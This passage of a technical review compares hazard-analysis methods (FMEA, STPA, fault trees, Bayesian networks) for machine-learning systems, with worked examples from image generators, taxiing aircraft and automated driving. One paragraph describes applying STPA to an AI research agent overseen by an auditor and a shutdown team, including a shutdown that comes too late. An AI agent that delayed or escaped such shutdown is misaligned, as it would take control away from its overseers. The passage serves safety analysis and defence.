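Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of the two methods. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine-learning products, and the interviews took place between June and August 2022. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. A discussion of about ten minutes followed. The interviewer alternated the order of the methods.

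The participants thought both methods would bring structure to their work, but they noticed that FMEA has no systematic step for considering how people will use the system. STPA does better because analysts start with the people affected and what they could lose. Some participants doubted, though, that arrows for control and feedback could represent social relationships. Neither method seemed easy to apply to the model itself. One research scientist said the functions of a large model are spread through it, without clear boundaries.

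STPA also seemed harder to introduce. Another research scientist said people like to think in a line, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, and want to intervene at one point on it. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

The interviews record first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. The interviewees also ran out of time to comment properly on loss scenarios, the step in which analysts explain why a command goes wrong. The interviews are better evidence about obstacles to adoption than about which method finds more problems.

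*Beyond the ML Model* comes closer to a test, because its lead author applied both methods to the same text-to-image product. The analyses drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The lead author did one FMEA and one STPA for each of three scopes, and each took 10 to 12 hours.

| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
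|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Each column adds up to 47, but this probably means little, since the analyst did not try to make the lists complete. Some findings overlapped. With both methods, the analyst found that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English ones. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the product less useful.

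STPA also found problems between teams. The responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. The product team also received no results from the filter that checks finished images, so it could set a wrong limit on the model without finding out. An analyst who examined only the model or the dataset would have had no reason to look for either problem.

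FMEA was more thorough within a process. The analyst found three to five ways that each of six data-filtering steps could fail. The FMEA of the product also includes very specific failures, such as a prompt filter that doesn't work on Arabic written in Latin letters. However, *Beyond the ML Model* doesn't list any failures that only FMEA revealed, so it offers weaker evidence of what STPA misses than of what FMEA misses.

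One person led all six analyses, which is a serious limitation. Someone who has just completed one table knows what to look for in the other, so it is hard to separate the effects of the method and of practice. Three co-authors commented on drafts, but none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The analyst also examined only some of the commands (four out of six for the training data) and left out the model's architecture. A second analyst might have drawn a different control structure and found other problems.

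The study's practical advice is still sensible. It recommends that the group responsible for a process do the FMEA and that people with a view of the whole system do the STPA. It also recommends starting the STPA first, because interactions are often harder to change later than individual parts.

### General-purpose AI

Participants in the 2022 interviews also asked how either method could work for a model with no defined use or very many uses. The losses that can result when a car brakes are fairly clear, but those from an image generator depend on who uses it and for what.

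In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image platforms that artists use for storyboards. From these cases they developed a guideline called PHASE. For the image platforms, they found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they narrowed it to making and publishing a particular storyboard, where an artist chooses the prompt, filters can block an image and someone decides whether to publish. This gives the general-purpose model a specific purpose, which makes the analysis possible. However, analysts would have to repeat the analysis for every use that matters, and they would miss any use that nobody thought of.

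PHASE also allows for components that change roles. The sepsis alarm normally advises a doctor, who decides what to do. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result with or without this rule, but a false alarm does more harm when doctors must follow it. A system's capabilities may also outgrow its safeguards after retraining, an update or a wider range of uses, so analysts using PHASE write loss scenarios for a system that was safe at launch. Analysts using conventional STPA usually assume that capabilities stay fixed.

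Mylius argues that the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models should use STPA. In 2025 their published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. His worked example is an AI agent that does research inside such a company. The controllers include the software around the agent, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. Analysts can consider what happens if the shutdown comes too late, or why pressure to finish the research might delay it, without understanding the inside of the model.

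The loss scenarios could then help check an assurance argument, the structured case that a system is safe enough. For example, if a safeguard works only while the agent lacks a certain skill, the company needs a test for that skill. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a pilot in which a company compares STPA's results with the hazards it has already identified.

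To show how much work the method takes, he points to a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of the company's services. According to the published account, Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start and found these defects then. The effort is modest, but the trial concerned service reliability rather than the behaviour of AI models. Published ratings also differ. Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of STPA as low compared with DeepSTPA, while Kou and colleagues rate them as high compared with FMEA.

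### Likelihoods and the analyst's diagram

The main objection to STPA is that it gives no likelihoods. In the braking example, the analysts learn that a flickering lamp can prevent braking, but not whether this will happen every week or once in the life of the fleet. They also can't tell whether it is more likely than releasing the brakes too soon. A team with forty scenarios and time to deal with ten therefore needs another way to choose among them.

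Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available basis when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Numerical methods can fail for events without precedent. This defence is reasonable for a new kind of AI agent but less persuasive for the braking car, because a fleet can record how often detections flicker, and engineers with a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour still need a numerical estimate.

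Mylius also suggests concentrating on the commands that could lead to the most serious losses, which amounts to ranking by severity alone. Some of the papers reviewed by Qi and colleagues combine STPA with methods that can use probabilities, such as fault trees and stochastic Petri nets, which model how a system moves between states at random times. Kou and colleagues leave quantitative analysis to future work.

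The dependence on the analyst's diagram is harder to answer. Qi and colleagues regard the four kinds of unsafe control action as complete, and they may be for any one command, but analysts apply them only to the commands in their diagram. If analysts left the monitor's ten-frame delay out of the braking example, they would probably assume that the fallback catches the flicker.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values and simplifications affect the result. They propose using several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, who compare their lists of hazards and scenarios. In their own case studies, the lead author did the analysis and the co-authors reviewed it. Comparing separate analyses would reveal what one analyst had noticed and another had missed, but not a delay left out of the design documents they had all received.

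## How do failures combine into an accident?

An FMEA covers failures one at a time, and STPA gives no likelihoods. Fault tree analysis partly fills both gaps. Engineers start from one dangerous event and work out which combinations of failures would cause it. If they have probabilities for the failures, they can calculate a probability for the event.

### Gates and cut sets

Engineers put the dangerous event at the top of the diagram, so they call it the top event. For the braking car, it could be "the car does not brake for a person in its path". They write its direct causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stop at basic events, which they do not break down further.

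Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them have to occur together. A simplified tree for the car has an OR gate at the top with three branches: the brake controller fails, the shared power supply fails, or the car misses the person. The third branch leads to an AND gate, because the network has to miss the person and the fallback has to stay inactive. Another OR gate sits below the inactive fallback, since either the radar also misses the person or the monitor does not switch over.

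A cut set is a combination of basic failures sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. Losing the power supply and the radar together would stop the car from braking, but this cut set is not minimal, because losing the supply is enough. The car's tree has four minimal cut sets, shown here with invented probabilities for one encounter with a person in the road:

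| Minimal cut set | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| Brake controller fails | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power supply fails | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Network misses the person (10⁻³) and radar misses the person (10⁻²) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Network misses the person (10⁻³) and monitor does not switch over (10⁻³) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first two cut sets are single points of failure, but the third contributes 10⁻⁵ of the 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ total, so a better radar would help more than a second power supply.

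Under an AND gate, engineers multiply the probabilities if the events are independent. Under an OR gate, the exact probability for two independent events is the sum minus the product. For the radar and the monitor, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or 0.01099. Engineers usually leave out the product and use 0.011, which slightly overestimates the probability. This shortcut is inaccurate for large probabilities. For two independent events with a probability of 50 percent each, it gives 100 percent instead of 75 percent. Learned components can have error rates of several percent per image, so engineers need to check the shortcut when they use such rates in a tree.

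Multiplying the probabilities is the riskier step. If the radar also missed half of the people the network misses, the third cut set would have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times the figure in the table.

### An aircraft that reads signs

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area it must not enter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, corrects and extends that analysis.

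A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead, and pre-processing turns the video into images like those used to train the network. For each image, the network outputs whether it detects a "No Entry" sign. Post-processing checks 12 of these outputs and confirms a sign if enough are positive. The braking controller then sends an alert to the flight warning system, which informs the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

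The network has little time to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres a second, and the network has to detect signs up to 85 metres away. At top speed, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking, and stopping at 6 m/s² takes another 20. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign.

The pilots also look out for signs, so the alert is an additional layer of protection. In a fault tree for "the aircraft enters the closed area", a missing alert would come under an AND gate together with "the pilot overlooks the sign". The assessment therefore rates a failure of the alert as minor and allows it a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour, far higher than the targets for the most critical systems.

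Dmitriev and colleagues distinguished between loss and malfunction of the alert function. According to Pai, they counted only unnecessary alerts as malfunctions and treated a missing alert as a loss in their fault tree. This is a mistake, though an understandable one, because the crew gets no warning in either case. A function is lost when it is unavailable, but an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both available and running. The difference affects which causes and remedies engineers consider. If they are looking for causes of a lost function, they think of a dead camera or a broken cable, and a self-test with a warning light would help with both. But the self-test would not detect a network's failure to recognise a sign in low sun.

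In the revised tree, the top event is a malfunction of the alert, either an unnecessary alert or a missing one. A wrong indication from the flight warning system, a random failure of other hardware, or a malfunction of the braking controller can each cause it. The controller malfunctions if it receives wrong input from the learned component, which may confirm a sign that isn't there or fail to confirm one that is. Pai describes the design as a single channel, in which a fault in any element compromises the whole. Every basic event in the tree is therefore a single point of failure.

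The tree follows aviation practice in leaving out mistakes in conventional software, because engineers control those through a rigorous development process. Pai departs from this practice by including the learned component's errors, which are performance insufficiencies rather than hardware failures. Pai defends this by arguing that a fault tree can include any event with a probability, and that this tree only sets a requirement and does not show that the network meets it.

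Pai keeps the budgets from the earlier assessment, so the correction changes the logic of the tree but not the figures. The objective for the alert is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight, assuming four-hour flights. The learned component gets a tenth of that, so its probability of failing to confirm a sign may be at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The assessment also assumes an average of two signs per flight, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

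Pai gives the halved figure, 2 × 10⁻⁴, "per flight" and elsewhere per taxi operation, but halving the budget makes sense only if the result applies to a single sign. Two signs then use up the full budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴. On a route with ten signs, the same detector's probability of missing a sign would be about 2 × 10⁻³ per flight, five times the budget.

The budget is also slightly too generous. Pai uses all of it for missed signs, although the event in the tree also includes false confirmations, and accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic. For these requirements, Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles a "No Entry" sign. Pai then derives requirements for single images from this budget.

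A design with two channels has a different tree. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) analyses a module for driverless trains in which a voter compares the two channels. The top event is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. This can happen if both channels fail at the same time, through their sensors or their perception software, or if the channels contradict each other and a transient hardware fault prevents the voter from handling the contradiction. As in Pai's tree, the basic events include the perception component failing to detect an obstacle while working as built. The analysis assumes that no other systematic faults remain, because the developers must meet SIL 4. This is a strong assumption even at that level of rigour.

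### Failures and deficiencies in one tree

A fault tree for a whole vehicle is too large for one person to draw reliably. Component fault trees divide the work by giving each component its own small tree, which shows how failures inside the component or at its inputs lead to failures at its outputs. For example, the camera's tree might have the output failure "blurred image", and the network's tree would have the same failure as an input. When engineers connect the components, the small trees join into one large tree. It contains the same information as a conventional fault tree, but a team can reuse the camera's tree in the next vehicle.

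*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, Siemens, 2023 conference presentation) extends component fault trees to component fault and deficiency trees. A deficiency combines a component's weakness with the condition that triggers it. For example, the weakness could be a detector's poor performance on dark clothing, and the trigger a person in dark clothing at dusk. The tree can therefore include performance insufficiencies as well as broken parts.

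Zeller's case study is PANORover, a rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians in camera images with a neural network called YOLO, and combines the two in a sensor fusion component. The two hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. The engineers built a fault tree for every component in the architecture model, working from the actuators back to the sensors, and then looked for the cut sets.

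The main benefit of analysing hardware faults and performance insufficiencies together is finding mixed cut sets, which contain both. In a hypothetical case, YOLO misses a person in dark clothing while an ultrasonic sensor is broken. If either sensor alone could prevent a collision, only the two failures together cause one. An analysis of hardware faults would list the broken sensor and a separate analysis of performance insufficiencies would list the missed person, but neither would list the combination.

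As with the braking car, reducing one hazard can increase the other. If the fusion component stops the rover whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, a collision requires both sensors to miss the person, but a phantom from one sensor is enough to cause an unintended stop. If it waits for both sensors to agree, the AND and OR gates swap, so one miss is enough for a collision and an unintended stop requires two phantoms. Engineers who draw only the collision tree would see that the first rule makes collisions less likely, but not that it makes unintended stops more likely.

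Zeller concludes from the case that the method is feasible and that the cut sets show where safeguards are missing. The analysis was purely qualitative because there was no approach yet for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. Zeller also questions whether the weakness and its trigger should always form one event. Keeping them separate seems safer when one condition affects several components. If heavy rain is included in both a camera deficiency and a radar deficiency, the tree shows the same rain as two unrelated events.

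A tree divided among experts can still be incomplete. *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) describes a check on the tree for a driver-assistance function that reads speed-limit signs. The engineers corrupted a horizontal line of pixels in simulated camera images. The line hid the sign until the car got closer, so the classifier recognised it late and the speed limit appeared at 29.1 seconds instead of 28.8. The tree had no path from corrupted pixels to a late reading, so the engineers added one. A delay of 0.3 seconds hardly matters for a speed limit, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about four metres further before braking for a pedestrian.

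### From a collision back to missed frames

"The detector misses an object" is an awkward basic event, because missing an object in a single frame rarely causes harm. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) replaces it with a pattern of errors over time. STEAM models how such patterns lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for identifying the dangerous patterns by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour through the design.

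In their example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and should stop after 15 seconds with 5 metres to spare. The hazardous behaviour is an interruption of braking, during which the car is assumed to speed up again if it is below its maximum speed. Afterwards it can compensate by braking harder, up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated how long the interruptions can last in total before a collision becomes possible, and how severe it could be on the car industry's scale from S0 to S3:

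| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These are worst cases. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of only 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to an impact at the same speed. One long interruption can always be worse than several short ones with the same total, so it was enough to calculate the effect of a single interruption.

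Some braking errors are less dangerous. If the car always brakes at half the required level, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 metres, because the planner keeps recalculating and increases the braking command as the gap shrinks.

The next step is to find which inputs would make the planner interrupt braking for that long. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle ahead. At ten frames a second, 19 such frames out of the 150 in the approach could cause a collision. The tracker receives detections from the neural network. It drops a vehicle only after several missed frames in a row, so it can mask some of the network's misses but never adds any. Therefore, if the network misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, its misses cannot cause a collision in this scenario.

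This limit is deliberately strict. A detector that misses every fifth frame, like the one under the flickering lamp in the STPA example, would miss 30 of 150 frames and exceed the limit, but this tracker would bridge every gap and the car would brake normally. In the STPA example, the same errors prevented braking because the planner needed five detections in a row. The number of tolerable errors depends on the components that receive the network's output, so a limit derived for one vehicle may be wrong for another with the same network.

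The backward reasoning stops at the neural network, because nobody can work out which images would produce the pattern. Engineers instead test how often the pattern occurs under different conditions, such as fog or unusual vehicles. They set the limit on its frequency from the acceptable crash rate. Suppose interrupted braking may cause at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, and the car approaches a stationary vehicle twice an hour (invented figures). If engineers cautiously assume that the pattern always leads to a collision, it may occur in at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ of approaches.

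Czarnecki and Kuwajima then compared the method with a real driving software stack in a detailed simulator. With the model adjusted to that car, an approach lasted 56 frames, and the model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They injected 23 to 27 consecutive misses at the worst moment and ran each number 100 times. No runs ended in a collision with 23 misses, but 17 percent did with 24, and all did with 27. The model's limit was lower mainly because it assumed stronger acceleration during the interruption than the simulated car produced.

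They propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames, which gives up most of the safety margin. The limit of 16 comes from a worst-case calculation, whereas 23 is based on 100 simulated approaches without a collision, a result that could be consistent with a collision rate of a few percent. A cautious team would keep the lower limit unless the network could not meet it.

The events in the resulting fault tree are error patterns. When Czarnecki and Kuwajima added a second possible error, an underestimate of the car's own speed, they could add the two probabilities because both were small. They applied the method to six scenarios, including a failure to yield at a stop sign. The method requires interfaces whose meaning engineers can state, so it does not work where modules exchange latent representations.

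### Weather, partial failures and Bayesian networks

The basic events in an ordinary fault tree are either true or false, and the calculation normally treats them as independent. Bad weather can violate both assumptions, because it can degrade a sensor without disabling it and can degrade several sensors at once.

A Bayesian network can represent both effects. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable can have more than two states. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. For example, a radar could have the states "working", "reduced range" and "failed", with probabilities that depend on the rain.

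In a small invented example, it rains heavily 10 percent of the time, and within each kind of weather the two sensors miss people independently:

| | Dry (90%) | Heavy rain (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network misses a person | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Radar misses a person | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Both miss the person | 0.01% | 2% | 0.209% |

A fault tree with the average rates would multiply 2.9 percent by 1.9 percent, giving 0.055 percent. The true probability of both sensors missing someone is nearly four times as high. The network can also be used to infer conditions from a failure. If both sensors have missed someone, the probability that it was raining heavily is about 96 percent, so an engineer would know where to look for improvements.

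The engineers could handle one condition without a new method, by calculating one tree for rain and another for dry weather and taking a weighted average. But five conditions with three states each would require 243 trees.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a Bayesian network for a driving system with two sensors. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, the other with dense traffic or distant objects. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, while in the Bayesian network the chance that an object is partly hidden depends on the traffic and the object's size. The gates are also probabilistic, with outcomes a few percent short of certain, since the same conditions don't always produce the same result.

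The two methods ranked the causes of failure differently. In the fault tree, hidden objects ranked third of the four causes by how strongly a change in their frequency affects the system's failure rate. In the Bayesian network they ranked first, mainly because dense traffic both hides objects and disturbs the second sensor. The fault tree also implied that the system would never fail without dense traffic, whereas in the Bayesian network eliminating dense traffic reduced the failure probability only by a factor of 3.6. The data were made up to resemble a realistic system, so the comparison shows that the choice of method can change the ranking, but not how often it does in practice.

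Gansch and colleagues draw the arrows from cause to effect, so they can ask what would happen if someone changed the system. In another of their examples, a camera detects objects better when the images are bright, but brightening all images before they reached the network raised the rate of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. The weather affects both the brightness and the detection rate, and brightness itself makes detection worse. Shifting the images towards medium brightness lowered the rate of missed objects to 5.39 percent.

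Researchers disagree about how much engineers need to know about causes. Gansch and colleagues think statistical association is not enough to argue that a system is safe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think engineers don't need to know what triggers an error, and that the trigger may be impossible to identify in a neural network. They think it is enough to divide the operating conditions into groups and measure the error rate in each. Each position seems right for a different task. Engineers can use measured error rates to check whether a finished system meets its limit, provided the groups cover the conditions on the road. To choose a remedy, they need to know the cause, as the brightness example shows.

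Bayesian networks need more information than fault trees. A variable with incoming arrows from four variables, each with three states, already needs a table with 81 rows, and the data may contain few examples of rare combinations such as snow, dense traffic and a small object. Expert estimates of probabilities are prone to bias, so Gansch and colleagues recommend taking the probabilities from data and having experts draw the arrows, though the experts can still forget one.

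*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses both methods at different stages. Early in development, engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which branch forwards from a failure to its possible consequences, to get a first indication of the risk. Later, they use a Bayesian network for the hazard scenario to confirm that the remaining risk is tolerable. This order makes sense because the Bayesian network needs data that engineers don't have early on, such as how often the detector fails in rain.

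## Can a learned component be given a failure probability?

Pai's fault tree for the taxiing aircraft includes the learned component's failure to confirm a "No Entry" sign as a basic event, which aviation engineers would normally leave out. The tree allows this event a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Engineers disagree about whether a network can have such a probability. If it can, they can work out how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. Otherwise, they can't use a fault tree to determine how good the network has to be.

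### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aircraft engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but not for software. Pai explains that the main guidance documents, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronics, omit failure probabilities by design. Programming mistakes are systematic faults, so developers have to find and correct them through a rigorous process. The more severe a failure would be, the more rigorous the process must be. A function whose failure would be severe gets both a high assurance level and a strict numerical target, but only the hardware has to meet the target.

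A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing guidance for machine learning in aircraft. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told a mailing list of safety engineers that the committee was discussing whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates. Opinions were divided in the same way as for conventional software. In a draft paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted both concepts for trained models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has neither. The committee's guidance was still unpublished in June 2026, but was planned for the end of the year according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on open-source software in safety-critical systems.

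*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to applying hardware methods to AI. Engineers derive hardware failure rates by measuring random failures, such as malfunctions caused by radiation, in parts whose functions they understand. Methods that focus on individual parts also miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole, so an AI system can be unsafe even if its components are reliable.

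The point about whole systems is correct, but it applies to any component's failure rate, including a brake controller's. It justifies doing an STPA as well, but it doesn't make the component's failure rate meaningless. The point about random failures is harder to answer, because a network with fixed weights does nothing at random.

### Fixed answers to unpredictable inputs

Pai answers that the inputs vary unpredictably even though the network does not. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, so the probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

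P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

A simplified example with invented figures has only four kinds of image, and the network gets each kind either always right or always wrong:

| View of the sign | Network's answer | Share of images at airport A | Share of images at airport B |
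|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 85% | 75% |
| Rain | Right | 9% | 9% |
| Low sun behind the sign | Wrong | 4% | 14% |
| Sign partly hidden | Wrong | 2% | 2% |
| Failure probability | | 6% | 16% |

The same network fails nearly three times as often at airport B. A failure probability therefore applies to a network under a particular operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use). If a supplier quotes the probability without the profile, the information is incomplete.

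If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, a network's generalisation error is its average score over all future inputs. Pai proves that for a network with two possible answers, such as "sign" and "no sign", this equals the failure probability. The result is useful because statisticians have well-established methods for estimating generalisation error from test data.

Before anyone can give a failure probability to a network that outputs a measurement, someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* treats a completely missed object as a failure, as well as any error so large that it is reasonable to assume the worst.

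The formula applies equally well to conventional software. For example, the clean-up routine in the braking car discards any box touching the edge of the image, so it fails with the probability that a pedestrian steps in from the side. Pai's complaint about EASA therefore seems justified, because if unpredictable inputs give a network a failure probability, they also give one to a faulty program.

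There is still a practical reason to treat the two differently. When developers find the fault in the clean-up routine, they correct it and have no reason to estimate how often it would have occurred. With a network, they expect some wrong answers to remain after training and usually can't correct them one at a time. A rigorous process does not remove these errors, so engineers need to know how common they are.

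*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests treating a learned component's failure probability much like that of hardware. Hardware has different probabilities of failure at different temperatures, and a network could similarly have different failure probabilities in different conditions. The paper proposes using an upper bound on the generalisation error rather than the error measured in tests, which may be too low by chance. Engineers would also have to include the probability that the computer running the network breaks down.

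The comparison with temperature fits the two airports well, but two copies of a network fail on the same image, whereas two chips at the same temperature normally fail at different times. Suppose aircraft visit 5,000 signs equally often, and the network recognises 4,999 of them every time and the last one never. On average it misses one sign in 5,000, which is exactly the budget. The design would meet the safety objective because the objective is an average. But no crew would ever get an alert at the last sign, and an airline that flies to that airport every day would probably find that unacceptable.

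### From a missed sign to a missed image

Pai uses the post-processing rule to turn the budget for a sign into a requirement for the network. The post-processing confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of 12 successive images, in any order, so it misses a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of them.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Pai assumes that p is the same for all 12 images and that a miss in one makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin. The probability of exactly i misses is

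C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 and seven misses, there are 792 ways to choose the images, so the probability is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and nine or more add very little.

The network would therefore miss a sign about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, a quarter of the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The miss rate would reach the budget at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets 0.124 as the limit for the true generalisation error, which nobody can measure exactly, and 0.1 as the limit for the share of misses in tests. The lower test limit leaves some margin for an unlucky choice of test images. It requires the network to detect at least 90 percent of the signs shown to it in tests, a proportion called recall.

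The recall requirement is only 90 percent, despite a budget of one miss in 5,000, because of the rule about the 12 images. Each extra miss needed to lose a sign multiplies the probability of losing it by another small number.

Dmitriev and colleagues had set a looser requirement for the same system. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation to the binomial for rare events. They allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image and confirmed a sign after 5 detections out of 12. Pai considers the justification for these choices weak and notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial is more precise.

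Putting their values into the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign, twice the budget for one sign. If at least 5 detections out of 12 are required, p would have to stay below about 0.17 to meet that budget. The 4 × 10⁻⁴ happens to equal the learned component's budget for a whole flight, before it is halved to allow for two signs. Either way, the choice of distribution and threshold affects the requirement as much as the safety objective does.

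### Twelve images of the same sign

The calculation is valid only if the 12 images are independent, and they are not. The camera takes them within about 1.2 seconds, and each shows almost the same scene as the one before, taken at most 1.5 metres closer. If low sun, dirt or a parked truck makes the network miss the sign in one image, the cause will probably still be there in the next.

In the worst case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. With p = 0.1, it would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the budget. Real images are somewhere between this case and full independence, but a small amount of clustering of misses is enough to exceed the budget. Independent misses already use 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the 2 × 10⁻⁴, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.5 in 10,000 approaches, for causes that hide the sign throughout the approach.

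Each detector in the table below misses the sign in 10 percent of images on average. The two middle rows use invented conditions.

| How the misses cluster | Missed signs | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| One approach in 1,000 with the sign hidden throughout, otherwise independent | 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
| Half the images missed in low sun (2% of approaches), about 9% otherwise | 8 × 10⁻³ | 39 times |
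| All 12 images missed or none | 1 × 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

In the low-sun row, the misses are still independent within each approach, as the formula requires. The budget is exceeded only because p is higher in some approaches than in others, which an average over all test images doesn't show.

Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the binomial model's assumption fails, but replies that the model serves only to set requirements. To show that the finished component meets them, engineers must use realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. The requirements would then be the minimum needed for the safety objective, and would meet it "by construction".

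The first part of this reply is sound. One of Pai's ten requirements directly limits missed signs to fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If engineers verify that requirement on real sequences, they count missed signs rather than missed images, so correlation doesn't distort the result.

The second part is less convincing. Random and clustered misses both lie between the best and worst cases, and all four detectors in the table meet the per-image requirement of 0.1, but only the first meets the safety objective. The requirement follows from the objective under the model's assumption, so without that assumption, p = 0.1 doesn't show that a network is good enough.

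Meeting the per-image figure isn't strictly necessary either. A network that missed exactly every third image would have a miss probability of 0.33 and fail the requirement badly. But it would detect the sign in 8 of every 12 images, so the post-processing would confirm every sign.

Each missed sign needs at least seven missed images, so the share of missed signs can't exceed 12/7 of the share of missed images, however the misses cluster. To guarantee that the share of missed signs is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, the per-image miss probability p must not exceed about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. This limit is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124, and the difference comes entirely from dropping the independence assumption.

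The assumption is even more tempting when the target is stricter. With p = 0.02, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of missing a sign, the kind of figure aviation expects of its most critical systems. But 98 percent recall is unremarkable, and few engineers would trust an aircraft to such a network based on 12 nearly identical pictures.

Pai includes one requirement that could have detected clustered misses, a limit of 0.187 on the share of misses among the 12 images. The limit is the mean of the binomial distribution plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. It corresponds to 2.2 images, so any group with three or more misses exceeds it. A network that behaves exactly as the model assumes, with p = 0.1, would exceed it in 11 percent of its groups, even though the confirmation rule allows up to six misses. It would be better to limit how often a group may contain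 seven or more misses, but that would repeat the requirement on missed signs.

The per-image figure is still useful during development. Engineers can calculate it easily after every training run, and a network that misses 30 percent of images probably needs more work. For the safety case, they have to count missed signs over whole approaches. This takes far more recordings, because 12 images of one sign count as a single trial.

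### False alarms

The requirements cover only missed signs, although false confirmations count against the same budget. Pai leaves false positives (detections of signs that aren't there) to future work and suggests a multinomial model, which can handle more than two kinds of outcome.

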